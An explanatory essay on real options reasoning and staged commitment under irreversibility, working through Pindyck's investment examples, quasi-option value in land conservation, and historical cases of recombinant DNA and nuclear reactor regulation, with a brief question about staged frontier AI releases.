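# Real options reasoning and staged commitment when failure may be irreversible

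## What a real option is and when staging an investment pays

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a later action on a real investment at a known cost. The action may be to begin, expand, delay or abandon a project. Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, gives the example of an oil company with a one-year lease on land that may hold oil. The company can drill if the oil price rises and let the lease lapse if it does not. The idea comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price up to some date. With a real option, the holder gets a plant, a mine or a new product instead of a share.

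In both cases, the holder takes the later action only if it is worth taking by then, and so keeps the gains while limiting the losses (Trigeorgis and Reuer, 2017, *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*). Trigeorgis and Reuer use the word "option" only for actual rights. A firm that scatters money over small ventures may claim to be keeping its options open, but it holds no options in this sense if those ventures give it no claim on anything later.

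A firm exercises a real option when it makes the main commitment, for instance by paying for the factory. Most of that money is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot get back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which can make only steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner could sell the plant to another steel company, but that company faces the same weak market and will pay little. Even trucks and computers, which almost any firm can use, resell for well below their purchase price. Economists call such investments irreversible.

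Staged commitment means splitting a project into steps and deciding after each one whether to continue or stop. Each payment then buys one step and the right to decide whether to take the next.

The usual test of an investment is its net present value, which is its expected gains minus its expected costs, each discounted to today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, 110 next year counts as 100 now, because 100 now would grow to 110 by then. Business schools commonly teach that a firm should invest whenever the discounted expected gains at least cover the cost. This rule works if the firm must decide today, but it can be badly wrong if the firm can wait.

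### A factory that can wait

Pindyck shows this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and stay there. The discount rate is 10 percent.

If the firm builds now, it sells one widget immediately for 100. After that it expects to earn 100 a year on average, forever, which is worth 1,000 today at a 10 percent discount rate. The factory is therefore worth 1,100 and costs 800, so its net present value is 300 and, by the textbook rule, the firm should build.

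Suppose the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen. If the price rises, the firm pays 800 in one year, which is 727 in today's money, for sales of 150 a year that are worth 1,500 today. The gain is 773. If the price falls, the firm does nothing.

| Value in today's dollars | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 800 | −200 | 300 |
| Wait, and build only after a rise | 773 | 0 | 386 |

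Waiting is worth 86 more than building now. If the price falls, the factory's future sales would be worth 500 against a cost of 800, a loss of 300. By waiting, the firm avoids that loss half the time, which is worth 150. It also pays later in the half of cases where it does build, which saves 36 in interest. But it gives up the first year's sale, worth 100.

The textbook rule fails here because it leaves out the value of the firm's option. Building today exercises the option, so the firm loses the 386 it was worth. The full cost of building now is therefore 800 plus 386, or 1,186, which is more than the 1,100 the factory is worth. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, counts this lost value as a sunk cost in addition to the money spent on the building.

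The gain from waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk. If the firm could fix next year's price in advance on a futures market, the factory would still be worth 300 today and waiting would still be better. The gain requires both uncertainty and irreversibility, a point Trigeorgis and Reuer make in general terms. If the price were certain to stay at 100, a year's delay would cut the value of building from 300 to 273, since the firm would lose a sale worth 100 and save only 73 in interest. If the price were uncertain but the firm could sell the factory back next year for the full 800, building now would be worth 414 and waiting would still be worth 386.

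Nor is waiting always right when both are present. Pindyck works out that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than 642, because the lost sale then outweighs the protection against a fall in price. At the original cost of 800 it should build at once if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent. (In models where a project's value moves continuously, the same reasoning gives a threshold, somewhere above cost, that the value must reach before the firm invests.)

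### A pilot before the project

The factory's owner can learn next year's widget price by waiting, because the price changes whether or not anyone builds. This is independent learning, in which information arrives with time and the firm doesn't have to act to get it. Often, though, a firm can find out whether a process works only by trying it. Learning that depends on acting in this way is called dependent learning, and it is the main reason for staging an investment.

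Suppose a project costs 100 and returns either 200 or nothing, with equal odds. Ignoring discounting, a firm that commits at once spends 100 for an average return of 100, so the project is worth 0. Now suppose the firm can first run a pilot that costs 10 and reveals the outcome. Half the time, the pilot shows that the project will return 200, so the firm invests 100 and gains 100. The other half, the firm stops, having lost only the 10 it spent on the pilot. The average gain from investing is therefore 50, and subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves 40.

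The good branch is 10 worse than before, because the firm has also paid for the pilot. The whole gain comes from dropping the bad branch, which saves 100 half the time.

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, gives an example in which the first stage is part of the project itself. The first phase costs 1 and has a 50% chance of completing the project. Otherwise, a second phase costing 4 is needed. The finished project pays 2.8. The expected cost of completion is 3, so a firm that had to commit to finishing would lose 0.2 on average and should not start. If the firm can abandon the project after the first phase, it should start, because it can stop rather than spend 4 to obtain 2.8. It then spends 1 for a 50% chance of receiving 2.8, which gives a net expected value of 0.4.

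The same paper contains a matching example of independent learning, with the opposite advice. A project pays 3.2 and costs 3 now, but next period the cost will be either 2 or 4. Starting now is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.6. Uncertainty about cost therefore favors starting in one example and waiting in the other, solely because the information arrives differently. Anyone who argues for "keeping options open" has to establish how the information arrives first, since the phrase fits both policies.

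Staging does not make every project worth doing. In Trigeorgis's oil example, a project costing 104 million dollars is worth 100 million, a loss of 4 million. The company can split the cost into 44 million now and 64.8 million next year, when the project will be worth either 180 million or 60 million. If it is worth 60 million, the company abandons it and saves 4.8 million by not making the second payment. Staging improves the project's value from −4 million to −1.33 million, so the company should still not invest. Staging helps little here because the company spends too much before it learns what the project is worth, and even in the bad case the project is worth only slightly less than the remaining payment.

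### Five conditions

The figure of 40 in the pilot example holds only under certain conditions. Repeating the calculation with one assumption changed at a time reveals five of them.

The firm must get the information before it makes the large commitment. If it has to sign for the full 100 before it sees the pilot's results, it spends 110 and gets 200 half the time, an average loss of 10. The information must also be accurate enough to act on. If the pilot is right only 80 percent of the time, the firm will build some failures and drop some successes, and staging is worth 20. At 60 percent, staging is worth 0, the same as committing without a pilot, and below that the pilot is not worth running.

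The firm must also be able to get the information without risking the large loss. A perfect pilot saves 50 on average, so staging is worth 50 minus the pilot's cost. Trigeorgis and Reuer mention a favourable case, in which a firm enters a new market and sells a little of its product for a while to learn whether customers want it. If a process can fail only at full scale, the firm has to stake the 100 to find out whether it works, and the value drops back to 0.

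The third condition is that the loss at each stage cannot exceed a known stake. Pindyck's comparison with a call option relies on this: if the project turns out to be worth little, the firm loses only what it spent to obtain the opportunity, which is 10 in the pilot example. If a failed pilot also leaves a clean-up bill, the firm must subtract half the bill from the value of staging, because the pilot fails half the time. A bill of 80 reduces that value from 40 to zero, and a bill of 200 turns it into a loss of 60, in which case the firm should not begin at all. If the bill has no known ceiling, the firm cannot do this calculation, and even a small chance of a loss from which it could not recover makes this a different problem.

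Abandonment means stopping a staged undertaking after bad news, which the decision-maker must be both able and willing to do. A firm that always goes ahead after a failed pilot loses 10 on average, the same as if the pilot's results had come too late. A firm that stops after half of its failed pilots gains 15 on average. Trigeorgis notes that delay alone gives no flexibility. If regulations oblige a firm to invest in some future year, the firm has a postponed commitment and no option. In the factory example, a firm under contract to build next year whatever the price has an investment worth 273, less than the 300 from building today. Trigeorgis and Reuer add that earlier contracts and competitors' actions can also force a firm to act.

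Finally, the opportunity has to last until the firm is ready to act. A patent may be about to expire, or, in Pindyck's other example, a competitor may be about to enter a market with room for only one firm. If the firm must build the factory now or never, it should build now and take the 300. Otherwise, waiting is better until the chance of losing the opportunity during the year exceeds about 22 percent. Such a threat drives preemption, which means acting early to stop a rival from acting first. In the pilot example, staging remains better than immediate commitment until the chance of losing the market reaches 80 percent, because immediate commitment was worth nothing to begin with. The threat of a rival is therefore a weaker reason to hurry when committing immediately is worth little.

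Small failures of several conditions can together do as much damage as the complete failure of one. If a pilot is right 80 percent of the time and the firm heeds bad news half the time, the value of staging falls from 40 to 5. A one-in-five chance that a rival takes the market in the meantime lowers it further, to 2.

### Two senses of "irreversible"

In general, something is irreversible if it is impossible, or prohibitively difficult or expensive, to undo. In the factory example, the word refers to money that the firm cannot recover. Elsewhere, it refers to harm that nobody can undo, such as the extinction of a species.

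Unrecoverable spending and irreversible harm often occur separately. A drug company that abandons a compound after years of laboratory work can't recover the money, but it may have hurt no one. Someone who releases an invasive species into a lake may spend almost nothing, but no amount of later spending will remove it.

For staged commitment, the distinction matters most at the third condition. A loss of the first kind cannot exceed what the firm spends on the stage. Harm has no fixed relation to spending, and even a cheap early stage can cause a great deal of it. The extreme case is ruin, a loss so large and permanent that no later decision can repair it. Ruin also removes the benefit that was supposed to justify the stage, because there is no next stage in which to use what the firm learned from the failure.

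Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, involves both kinds of irreversibility. Developers sink large sums into each new model, and some defend releasing successively stronger models as a way to learn about harms while those harms are still small. The question is whether the five conditions hold for that practice when a stage might itself cause ruin.

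## 1974 to 1994: economists put a value on delay

Economists first worked out the value of keeping an irreversible choice open when they studied wild land. A government that leaves a forest alone this year can still clear it next year, but it cannot get the old forest back after clearing it. Cost-benefit analysts used to ignore this difference by replacing each unknown future benefit with its average and picking the plan with the highest total. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this practice favors development too much, and the economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, counted himself among the analysts who had followed the earlier practice.

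### The value of leaving land alone for now

Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) sets out the argument in its simplest form. The owner of a tract of wild land decides in each of two periods whether to develop it, and development can't be undone. The owner knows what development would earn immediately but doesn't yet know what the land will be worth if it stays wild. For example, a plant growing there might turn out to have medical uses.

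Suppose developing the land now is worth 60 in total and developing it in the second period is worth 50, so starting early adds 10. If the land stays wild throughout, it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds.

An owner who ignores the chance of learning compares averages and develops now, because that is worth 60, while developing later is worth 50 and never developing is worth 50 on average. An owner who will know the land's value before the second period does better to wait, then keep the land wild if it proves to be worth 100, or develop it, which is worth 50, if the wild land proves to be worth nothing. That plan is worth 75 on average.

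| Plan | Wild land worth 0 | Wild land worth 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then develop whatever happens | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Leaving the land alone in the first period is worth 50 if the owner will learn nothing before the second period, and 75 if he will learn the value of the wild land by then. The difference of 25 is the quasi-option value, the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open when information will arrive before the next decision. In general, it equals the average payoff from making the better choice in each case minus the higher of the two choices' average payoffs. It can never be negative, since an informed owner can still do what he would have done without the information. It is zero if the information could not change his decision. For example, if the wild land could be worth only 0 or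 40, he would develop it later in either case.

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to "option value" because other economists were already using that term for an amount that, unlike quasi-option value, depends on the owner's dislike of risk.

The owner should still develop at once if the head start is worth more than the quasi-option value of 25. Myrick Freeman, an environmental economist, argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. If developing now were worth 90, waiting would be worth 15 less. Without the prospect of news, waiting would be worth 40 less, so the quasi-option value would still be 25.

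Economists use "quasi-option value" for two different amounts. The first is the 25 that corrects the mistake of a planner who ignores learning. Deducting it from the 60 that development seems to be worth leaves 35, which is less than 50, so he rightly waits. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, therefore proposed calling this amount a quasi-option tax. The second is what the planner gains over the best plan he could commit to today, which is 75 minus 60, or 15. The OECD prefers this definition in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis. The two amounts are equal only if the planner would have left the land alone anyway.

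In a 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a perennial teosinte, a wild relative of corn that researchers had found through a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers have to replant corn every year, and breeders hoped to make it perennial by transferring the trait from this plant. Clearing the area would have destroyed the teosinte. Fisher and Hanemann imagined a planner who, the year before the discovery, gave the land a 25 percent chance of yielding any benefit of this kind. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from development and less than $0.8 billion from preservation. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so the planner should develop only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of leaving the land alone by at least that much. They made up some of these numbers, so the example demonstrates the method but is little guide to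 the land's real value.

There is little evidence from real forests. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it. But this uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits the forest brings to other countries.

The simple model also allows only full development or none. Graham-Tomasi proved that if a planner can develop any share of the land, with diminishing returns, expecting to learn will also lead him to develop no more at first, and usually less, than he otherwise would. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some other conclusions need changing once partial development is possible. Climate economists later found situations where expecting to learn weakens the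 case for caution.

### When only development brings the news

Arrow and Fisher's result assumes independent learning, in which information arrives whether or not the owner develops. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that the result can fail when learning is dependent. Fisher and Hanemann, who gave the two kinds of learning these names, accepted the point in their 1985 paper.

Suppose the owner can find out what the wild land is worth only by developing part of it, and that a tenth is enough. That tenth earns 6, and an informed choice about the rest is worth 90 percent of 75, or 67.5. The whole plan is worth 73.5, compared with 60 for developing everything now. If he leaves the whole tract alone, he learns nothing and the land is worth only 50, so the plan that looks most cautious is now the worst of the three.

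Fisher and Hanemann concluded that how much the owner should develop depends crucially on how much information each amount of development produces. They called this relationship the information production function. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals everything, in which case the owner should develop as little as he can. If the chance of learning the truth instead equals the share of the land developed, so that developing half the tract gives even odds of finding out, the best share to develop at first is 70 percent. That plan is worth about 62, barely more than developing everything.

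They also doubted that dependent learning is common in decisions about wild land. An oil company that is uncertain what development off the California coast would earn probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out. More often, they argued, the uncertainty is about what development will destroy, and people can resolve that with separate research, such as testing the medicinal properties of local plants. Somebody has to decide to pay for that research, but nobody has to clear the land to do it. Whether people can learn what they need without developing the land is a question of fact in each case, and the answer can determine the right policy.

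The example also assumes that developing a tenth of the land harms only that tenth. Suppose instead that the access road drives a rare species out of the entire tract. The owner then learns what the species was worth only after losing it. He can only develop the rest, which yields 45. With the 6 from the first tenth, he gets 51, less than if he had developed everything at once.

### How far above cost a project should be

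Finance scholars studied the same problem for firms. Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977 for a company's opportunities to make further investments, which he thought accounted for much of its market value. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when a firm should make an investment that it can postpone indefinitely. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work together in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

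In the version that Pindyck presents, a firm can at any time pay a sunk cost I and receive a project worth V. The value V moves up and down by random percentages. Its volatility is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The firm always knows what the project is worth today but never what it will be worth tomorrow. It should invest as soon as V reaches the threshold

V∗ = I × b/(b − 1).

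The number b, which is always greater than 1, measures how heavily the firm should discount a payment that will come only if V rises far enough. If V is 100 today, a dollar that arrives when V first reaches a higher level T is worth (100/T)^b dollars today. If b is 2, a dollar that arrives when V first reaches 200 is worth 25 cents today.

This is enough to find the threshold by trial. Suppose the project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, so investing now would gain nothing, and b is 2. Waiting to invest until V reaches 150 would gain 50, which is worth 22 today. Waiting for 200 would gain 100, worth 25 today. Waiting for 300 would gain 200, but this is also worth only 22 today, because V may take very long to reach 300 or never reach it. The best plan is to invest at 200, which is what the formula gives.

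Three rates determine b: the interest rate r, the volatility σ and the payout rate δ. The payout rate is the income that a finished project yields each year as a share of its value, like the rent from an apartment building. A firm that waits gives up this income, so δ is the cost of delay. The full expression is

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² ).

If r and δ are both 4 percent, this simplifies to b = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20 percent, σ² is 0.04, the square root is 1.5 and b is 2. The firm should then wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel also found a threshold of twice the cost using figures they considered reasonable. At a volatility of 40 percent, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

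These are large corrections to the textbook rule, and the volatilities are not extreme. Pindyck regards 20 or 30 percent a year as conservative for many projects.

Higher volatility makes the right to invest more valuable but makes the firm slower to use it. In the example where the project costs 100 and is currently worth 100, the right is worth 25 at a volatility of 20 percent and about 45 at 40 percent. Pindyck sees both effects among oil companies in the mid-1980s, when the oil price had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them.

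The threshold also depends heavily on the cost of delay. With a payout rate of 8 percent instead of 4 and the other figures unchanged, the firm should invest once the project is worth about 1.4 times its cost. As the payout rate rises further, the threshold approaches the cost and the textbook rule becomes correct. If the payout rate were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

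Fisher argued in 1997 that the land economists and the investment economists had found the same quantity. He wrote that in both cases the option has value only because the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it. His proof works if the decision-maker would wait even without the prospect of news. Otherwise, the quasi-option value differs from the gain from being able to wait. The two amounts are 25 and 15 for the tract of land, and about 114 and 86 for the widget factory. The OECD chapter cites a later proof by Christian Traeger that the two concepts are distinct but related. Either amount, correctly used, leads to the same choice.

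More importantly, the formula assumes that the firm's payoff when it decides is the larger of V − I and zero. The firm gets zero if it stays out, however badly the project would have turned out. Uncertainty adds to the option's value because of this floor. Suppose a project costs 100 and next year will be worth either 90 or 110, with equal odds. The right to decide then is worth 5 on average, ignoring interest. If the project will instead be worth either 50 or 150, the right is worth 25, because the good outcome has improved by 40 and the firm still declines the bad one.

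In the model, the project's value V can fall to zero but no lower, so a firm that invests can never lose more than the amount invested, I. Clean-up bills and harm to outsiders do not fit the model. Because the threshold formula assumes that losses are bounded, nobody can use it to show that a real project's losses are bounded.

### Why only bad news counts

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, showed that although volatility spreads a project's possible values in both directions, only possible bad news gives a firm reason to wait. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will soon prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. Possible good news does not affect the decision, because an investor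 who has already committed will benefit from it anyway.

The tract of land can serve as a check. By waiting, the owner loses 10, the value of the head start. If he develops now, there is a 50% chance he will later learn that he destroyed something worth 100 to get something worth 50, a loss of 50. The expected loss from developing now is therefore 25, which is more than 10, so he should wait.

Making the good news for development even better does not change the decision. Suppose that, in the case where the wild land has no value, it is also a breeding ground for disease that would cost 1,000 if left alone. Developing now looks much better on average, but an owner who waits will discover the problem and develop then, losing only the same head start as before. Worse news for development does matter. If the land's possible value as wilderness rises from 100 to 200, the expected mistake rises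 from 25 to 75. Maoz, a later writer on investment, calls this the bad news principle.

Bernanke notes that, under this principle, an investor may be right to go ahead with a project of small net present value while deferring one with an enormous net present value. The second project may be more exposed to bad news that is about to arrive.

He used the principle to explain why investment sometimes collapses across a whole economy. In his example, energy exporters unexpectedly form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Firms can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they cannot later convert one kind into the other. They may stop buying either kind until the cartel's future becomes clearer, even though in every period buying machines looks better than holding on to the money.

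Bernanke adds that uncertainty has no such effect if it is unlikely to shrink soon. An investor who would know no more next year than today gains nothing from waiting, however bad the possible outcomes.

### Building to learn and waiting for prices

The land economists treated independent and dependent learning as separate cases, but a large construction project usually involves both. Pindyck combined them in his 1993 journal article *Investments of Uncertain Cost*. He distinguished two reasons a firm might not know what a project will cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the work will take, and the firm resolves it only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about things outside the project, such as wages, the price of materials and government regulations, which change whether or not the firm is building.

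Let K be the expected cost of finishing the project and s the rate at which the firm spends. In Pindyck's model, K changes over a short time dt by

dK = −s dt + β√(sK) dz + γK dw,

where dz and dw are unrelated random shocks. The first term is ordinary progress, since each dollar spent leaves on average one dollar less to spend. The second represents technical surprises, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. It disappears when s is zero, so a firm that has stopped building learns nothing about the difficulty of the work. The third term represents outside prices and rules, and it continues even when the site is idle. The firm should keep building as long as K is below a certain threshold, and stop or stay out when K is above it.

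The two kinds of uncertainty move this threshold in opposite directions. With only technical uncertainty and no interest, the firm should begin if K is less than (1 + β²/2) times the value of the finished project. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half its average, the threshold is 1.2 times that value, so the firm should start some projects that it expects to lose money on, like the two-phase project described earlier.

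Uncertainty about input costs affects the decision to build much more than technical uncertainty does. Pindyck takes a project worth 10 on completion, with interest at 5 percent and spending of at most 2 a year. If the cost is certain, the firm should build only if it is 8.9 or less. Technical uncertainty of just under half the average cost raises this limit to 10.7. If input costs instead have a volatility of 20 percent a year, the limit falls to 4.9, and with both kinds of uncertainty it is 5.9. The project then has to be worth well over its expected cost before the firm should begin, even though the firm could learn by building. Pindyck expects the opposite result mainly in research and development, where technical uncertainty matters far more.

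Pindyck acknowledges that Roberts and Weitzman had already argued in 1981 for starting early. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin used the Roberts and Weitzman model to assess demonstration plants for synthetic fuels, and found that the information the plants provided about costs could justify building them.

Pindyck admits to one simplification. A firm can sometimes reduce the technical uncertainty before construction by commissioning an engineering study, so it can build now, study first, or give up. As with research on wild plants, the claim that one can learn only by going ahead needs checking before anyone relies on it.

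Pindyck tested the model on a decision that many American electric utilities faced at the end of 1982, which was whether to finish nuclear plants they had begun. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down in 1979, and the cost of new nuclear plants was rising sharply. A kilowatt of nuclear capacity was worth about $2,000, in 1985 dollars, and utilities expected to spend an average of $1,435 over about ten years to build it, so by the usual test the average plant was worth building.

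Pindyck estimated technical uncertainty from the differences in expected cost between plants after accounting for plant type, region and the builder's experience. Depending on the method, the standard deviation was 17 to 46 percent of the expected cost. He estimated input cost uncertainty from yearly changes in the average expected cost, which gave a volatility of 7 to 20 percent. Most of this volatility came from continual changes in regulation, while labor and material prices contributed less. The table gives the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should have built.

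| Technical uncertainty | Input costs certain | Input cost volatility 7% | Input cost volatility 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| 17% of expected cost | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| 46% of expected cost | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

If technical difficulty had been the only unknown, utilities should have gone ahead with the average plant at $1,435 per kilowatt. Even at the lower estimate of input cost volatility, they should not have, because the highest expected cost that justified building fell below $1,300. At the higher estimate, they should have stopped work on plants as much as 40 percent complete. The right to build an average plant was worth $121 per kilowatt with no uncertainty and more than $460 at the higher volatility, although the utility should not yet have used it.

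The table also shows why working out the two effects separately and then combining them gives the wrong limit. The larger technical uncertainty alone raises the limit of $1,550 by 21 percent, and the smaller input cost volatility alone lowers it by 19 percent. Applying both percentages in turn gives $1,518, which is enough to approve the average plant, but the correct limit with both effects is $1,293.

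Pindyck concludes that these figures seem to justify the cancellations some utilities made at the time. This is plausible for Marble Hill in Indiana, which its owner abandoned at 35 percent complete, but less so for the Zimmer plant, abandoned at more than 90 percent. Finishing the last tenth of an average plant would have cost less than $150 per kilowatt, far below every limit in the table. Zimmer's cancellation fits the model only if its remaining costs were several times higher than that.

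The result for the average plant is more robust than the exact limits. If construction took only five years, the limit at the lower estimates of both uncertainties would rise from $1,260 to $1,397, still below $1,435. The range for input cost volatility is wide because Pindyck had only six years of data. The volatility was 7 percent if utilities had expected the steep rise in costs of those years, and 20 percent if they had expected a slower rise. He also assumes that a utility could halt construction at no cost and resume it later, which makes stopping look better than it would be in practice.

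In the calculation, the most a utility can lose is the money it spends on construction. Pindyck fixes the value of the finished plant at $2,000 per kilowatt, so the possibility of a reactor accident affects the decision only through regulations that make plants more expensive to build. He does not count the harm an accident might do to people living nearby.

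## 1980 to 1988: trial and error with technologies that can cause disasters

In the 1980s several writers on public policy focused on the harm to outsiders that Pindyck's reactor calculation leaves out. They didn't use option formulas. They started from incrementalism, which the political scientist Charles Lindblom had championed. It holds that because nobody can think a complex policy through in advance, a government should take a small step, see what goes wrong, correct it and then take another.

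Trial and error is staged commitment applied to public policy and depends on the same five conditions. The writers disagreed about what to do when the first mistake could be a disaster.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that a society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage and note that later writers cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

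The knowledge comes late because people learn about a technology's effects largely by using it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only once people have deployed a technology widely and built their economic and social lives around it. The same process makes the technology hard to change. Once a town has spread out along its roads, for example, it can't restrict cars without stranding the people who moved to its edges.

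Collingridge therefore saw that information may arrive after the large commitment, when stopping has become expensive. In the pilot example, the firm knows when it is committing because it has to pay 100. A society may never decide to commit, because its commitment builds up as millions of people adapt to the technology.

His remedy was to favor choices that are easy to correct. A mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. According to Genus and Stirling, he proposed keeping several technologies available so that a society does not rely on one, choosing designs that still work tolerably if the planners were wrong, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones. A utility building twenty small power stations can cancel the last five if demand is lower than expected, but a utility building a single giant station has to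 finish it or write it off.

To follow this advice, planners must judge early which technologies they will be able to correct, but Collingridge himself says they know little at that stage. As a partial answer, Genus and Stirling suggest that experience with similar technologies may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes. The advice is less helpful for a technology whose first serious error could be irreversible, except as a reason to choose a different one.

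### Five strategies for averting catastrophe

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1986) asked why dangerous civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and how regulators manage hazards when they cannot safely wait for errors. They had expected trial and error to fail, because one trial can expose a whole country and some damage is permanent. Evidence of harm can also take decades to appear, as it did with the pesticide DDT, which took about 25 years. Regulators also could not monitor all of the more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use.

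Morone and Woodhouse accepted that the country might simply have been lucky, or that some of the harm had yet to appear. But they also found that regulators had been using five strategies, though seldom all of them together:

- Protect against the worst outcomes first, both by preventing accidents and by limiting the damage from those that happen anyway.
- Err on the side of caution while the danger is uncertain.
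- Test risks deliberately instead of waiting for experience to reveal them.
- Set priorities, since nobody can study every hazard equally.
- Learn from the errors that do occur.

The first and third strategies address two of the five conditions: that each stage's loss is bounded, and that the information can be obtained without risking the large loss. An option formula assumes a limit on losses, whereas Morone and Woodhouse treated that limit as something regulators have to create. Their two most detailed cases show that this is much easier for some technologies than for others.

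### Recombinant DNA: containment first, then tests

In recombinant DNA research, scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed inserting DNA from a virus that can cause tumors in animals into a bacterium common in the human gut. Colleagues worried that a laboratory worker might become infected and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, and Berg canceled the experiment.

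In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and they did. The following February, participants at an international conference at Asilomar, California, kept that moratorium and agreed on safety rules for the other experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

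The NIH banned six types of experiment, including any that used more than ten liters of culture or deliberately released altered organisms. It ranked the rest by potential hazard and required stricter containment for the more hazardous ones. The strictest containment required airlocks, systems to decontaminate the air, and shower rooms. Researchers also had to use approved host bacteria, usually a laboratory strain called *E. coli* K-12, and for the more dangerous work the host had to be too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

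With these limits in place, researchers tested whether the danger was real. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within days. Stool samples taken over two years from 64 people who worked with the strain contained none of it. The NIH also funded an attempt to create a dangerous organism. Researchers put a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and much less often than the virus alone.

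The NIH relaxed its rules as this evidence came in. In 1978 it cut the biological containment required for K-12 experiments to the lowest level, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines. By the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment, although it decided against abolishing the guidelines.

The evidence had gaps, partly because K-12 can settle more easily in people taking antibiotics. Critics pointed out that the sick mice had caught the virus by a route that did not exist before gene splicing. They also suspected that scientists had united to avoid outside regulation, and the NIH both funded the research and policed it. Morone and Woodhouse doubted that self-interest explained the consensus, because the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role and experts kept arguing about reactors. They gave more weight to biologists' ability to check their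 estimates by experiment. By the time Morone and Woodhouse wrote, researchers had carried out thousands of experiments with no known harm to health.

The case came close to meeting all five conditions. Researchers learned about the danger before the work became widespread, and they could study it using weakened bacteria without risking an epidemic. Containment limited the harm an accident could do. Scientists were willing to stop, and the research was still worth doing after the delay.

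### Nuclear reactors: when the containment no longer sufficed

Reactor regulation began with similar caution. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up a safety committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee wanted each reactor to stand in an empty zone, surrounded by a second zone with no more than 10,000 residents. It rejected a site near Chicago for one large test reactor, and the commission moved the reactor to the Idaho desert.

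The committee was less firm about another reactor, planned near Schenectady, New York. It feared that moving the project to Idaho would damage America's lead in atomic energy, so it reluctantly said that the New York site might be acceptable. The laboratory then offered to enclose the reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. By the late 1950s the commission required containment for every reactor.

Scientists could test some of the dangers. Herbert Kouts's *Technical Concerns* describes how researchers deliberately destroyed small research reactors because people had feared that an accident might resemble an atomic bomb. In one test they shot the control elements out of the core, and a long series of tests in Idaho examined the causes and results of such destruction. But Morone and Woodhouse considered a controlled accident in a full-size power plant impractical. Researchers could not determine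 from small tests how a large melted core would behave.

The commission nevertheless let reactors move closer to cities, largely under pressure from industry, which found remote sites scarce and long transmission lines expensive. In return, it required containment buildings to withstand the worst accident that regulators considered credible. The largest reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but in 1966 utilities ordered 21 that were six times as powerful. If the cooling failed in a reactor of that size, the core might melt through its vessel and then through the floor of the building.

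Engineers proposed steel devices to catch a melted core, as well as larger or multiple containment shells, but none was certain to keep the radioactive material inside. In 1967 the commission decided to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns, with more backup systems and stronger emergency cooling.

The biologists' limits had loosened because tests were reassuring. Reactor limits loosened for commercial reasons, before anyone could run the decisive test.

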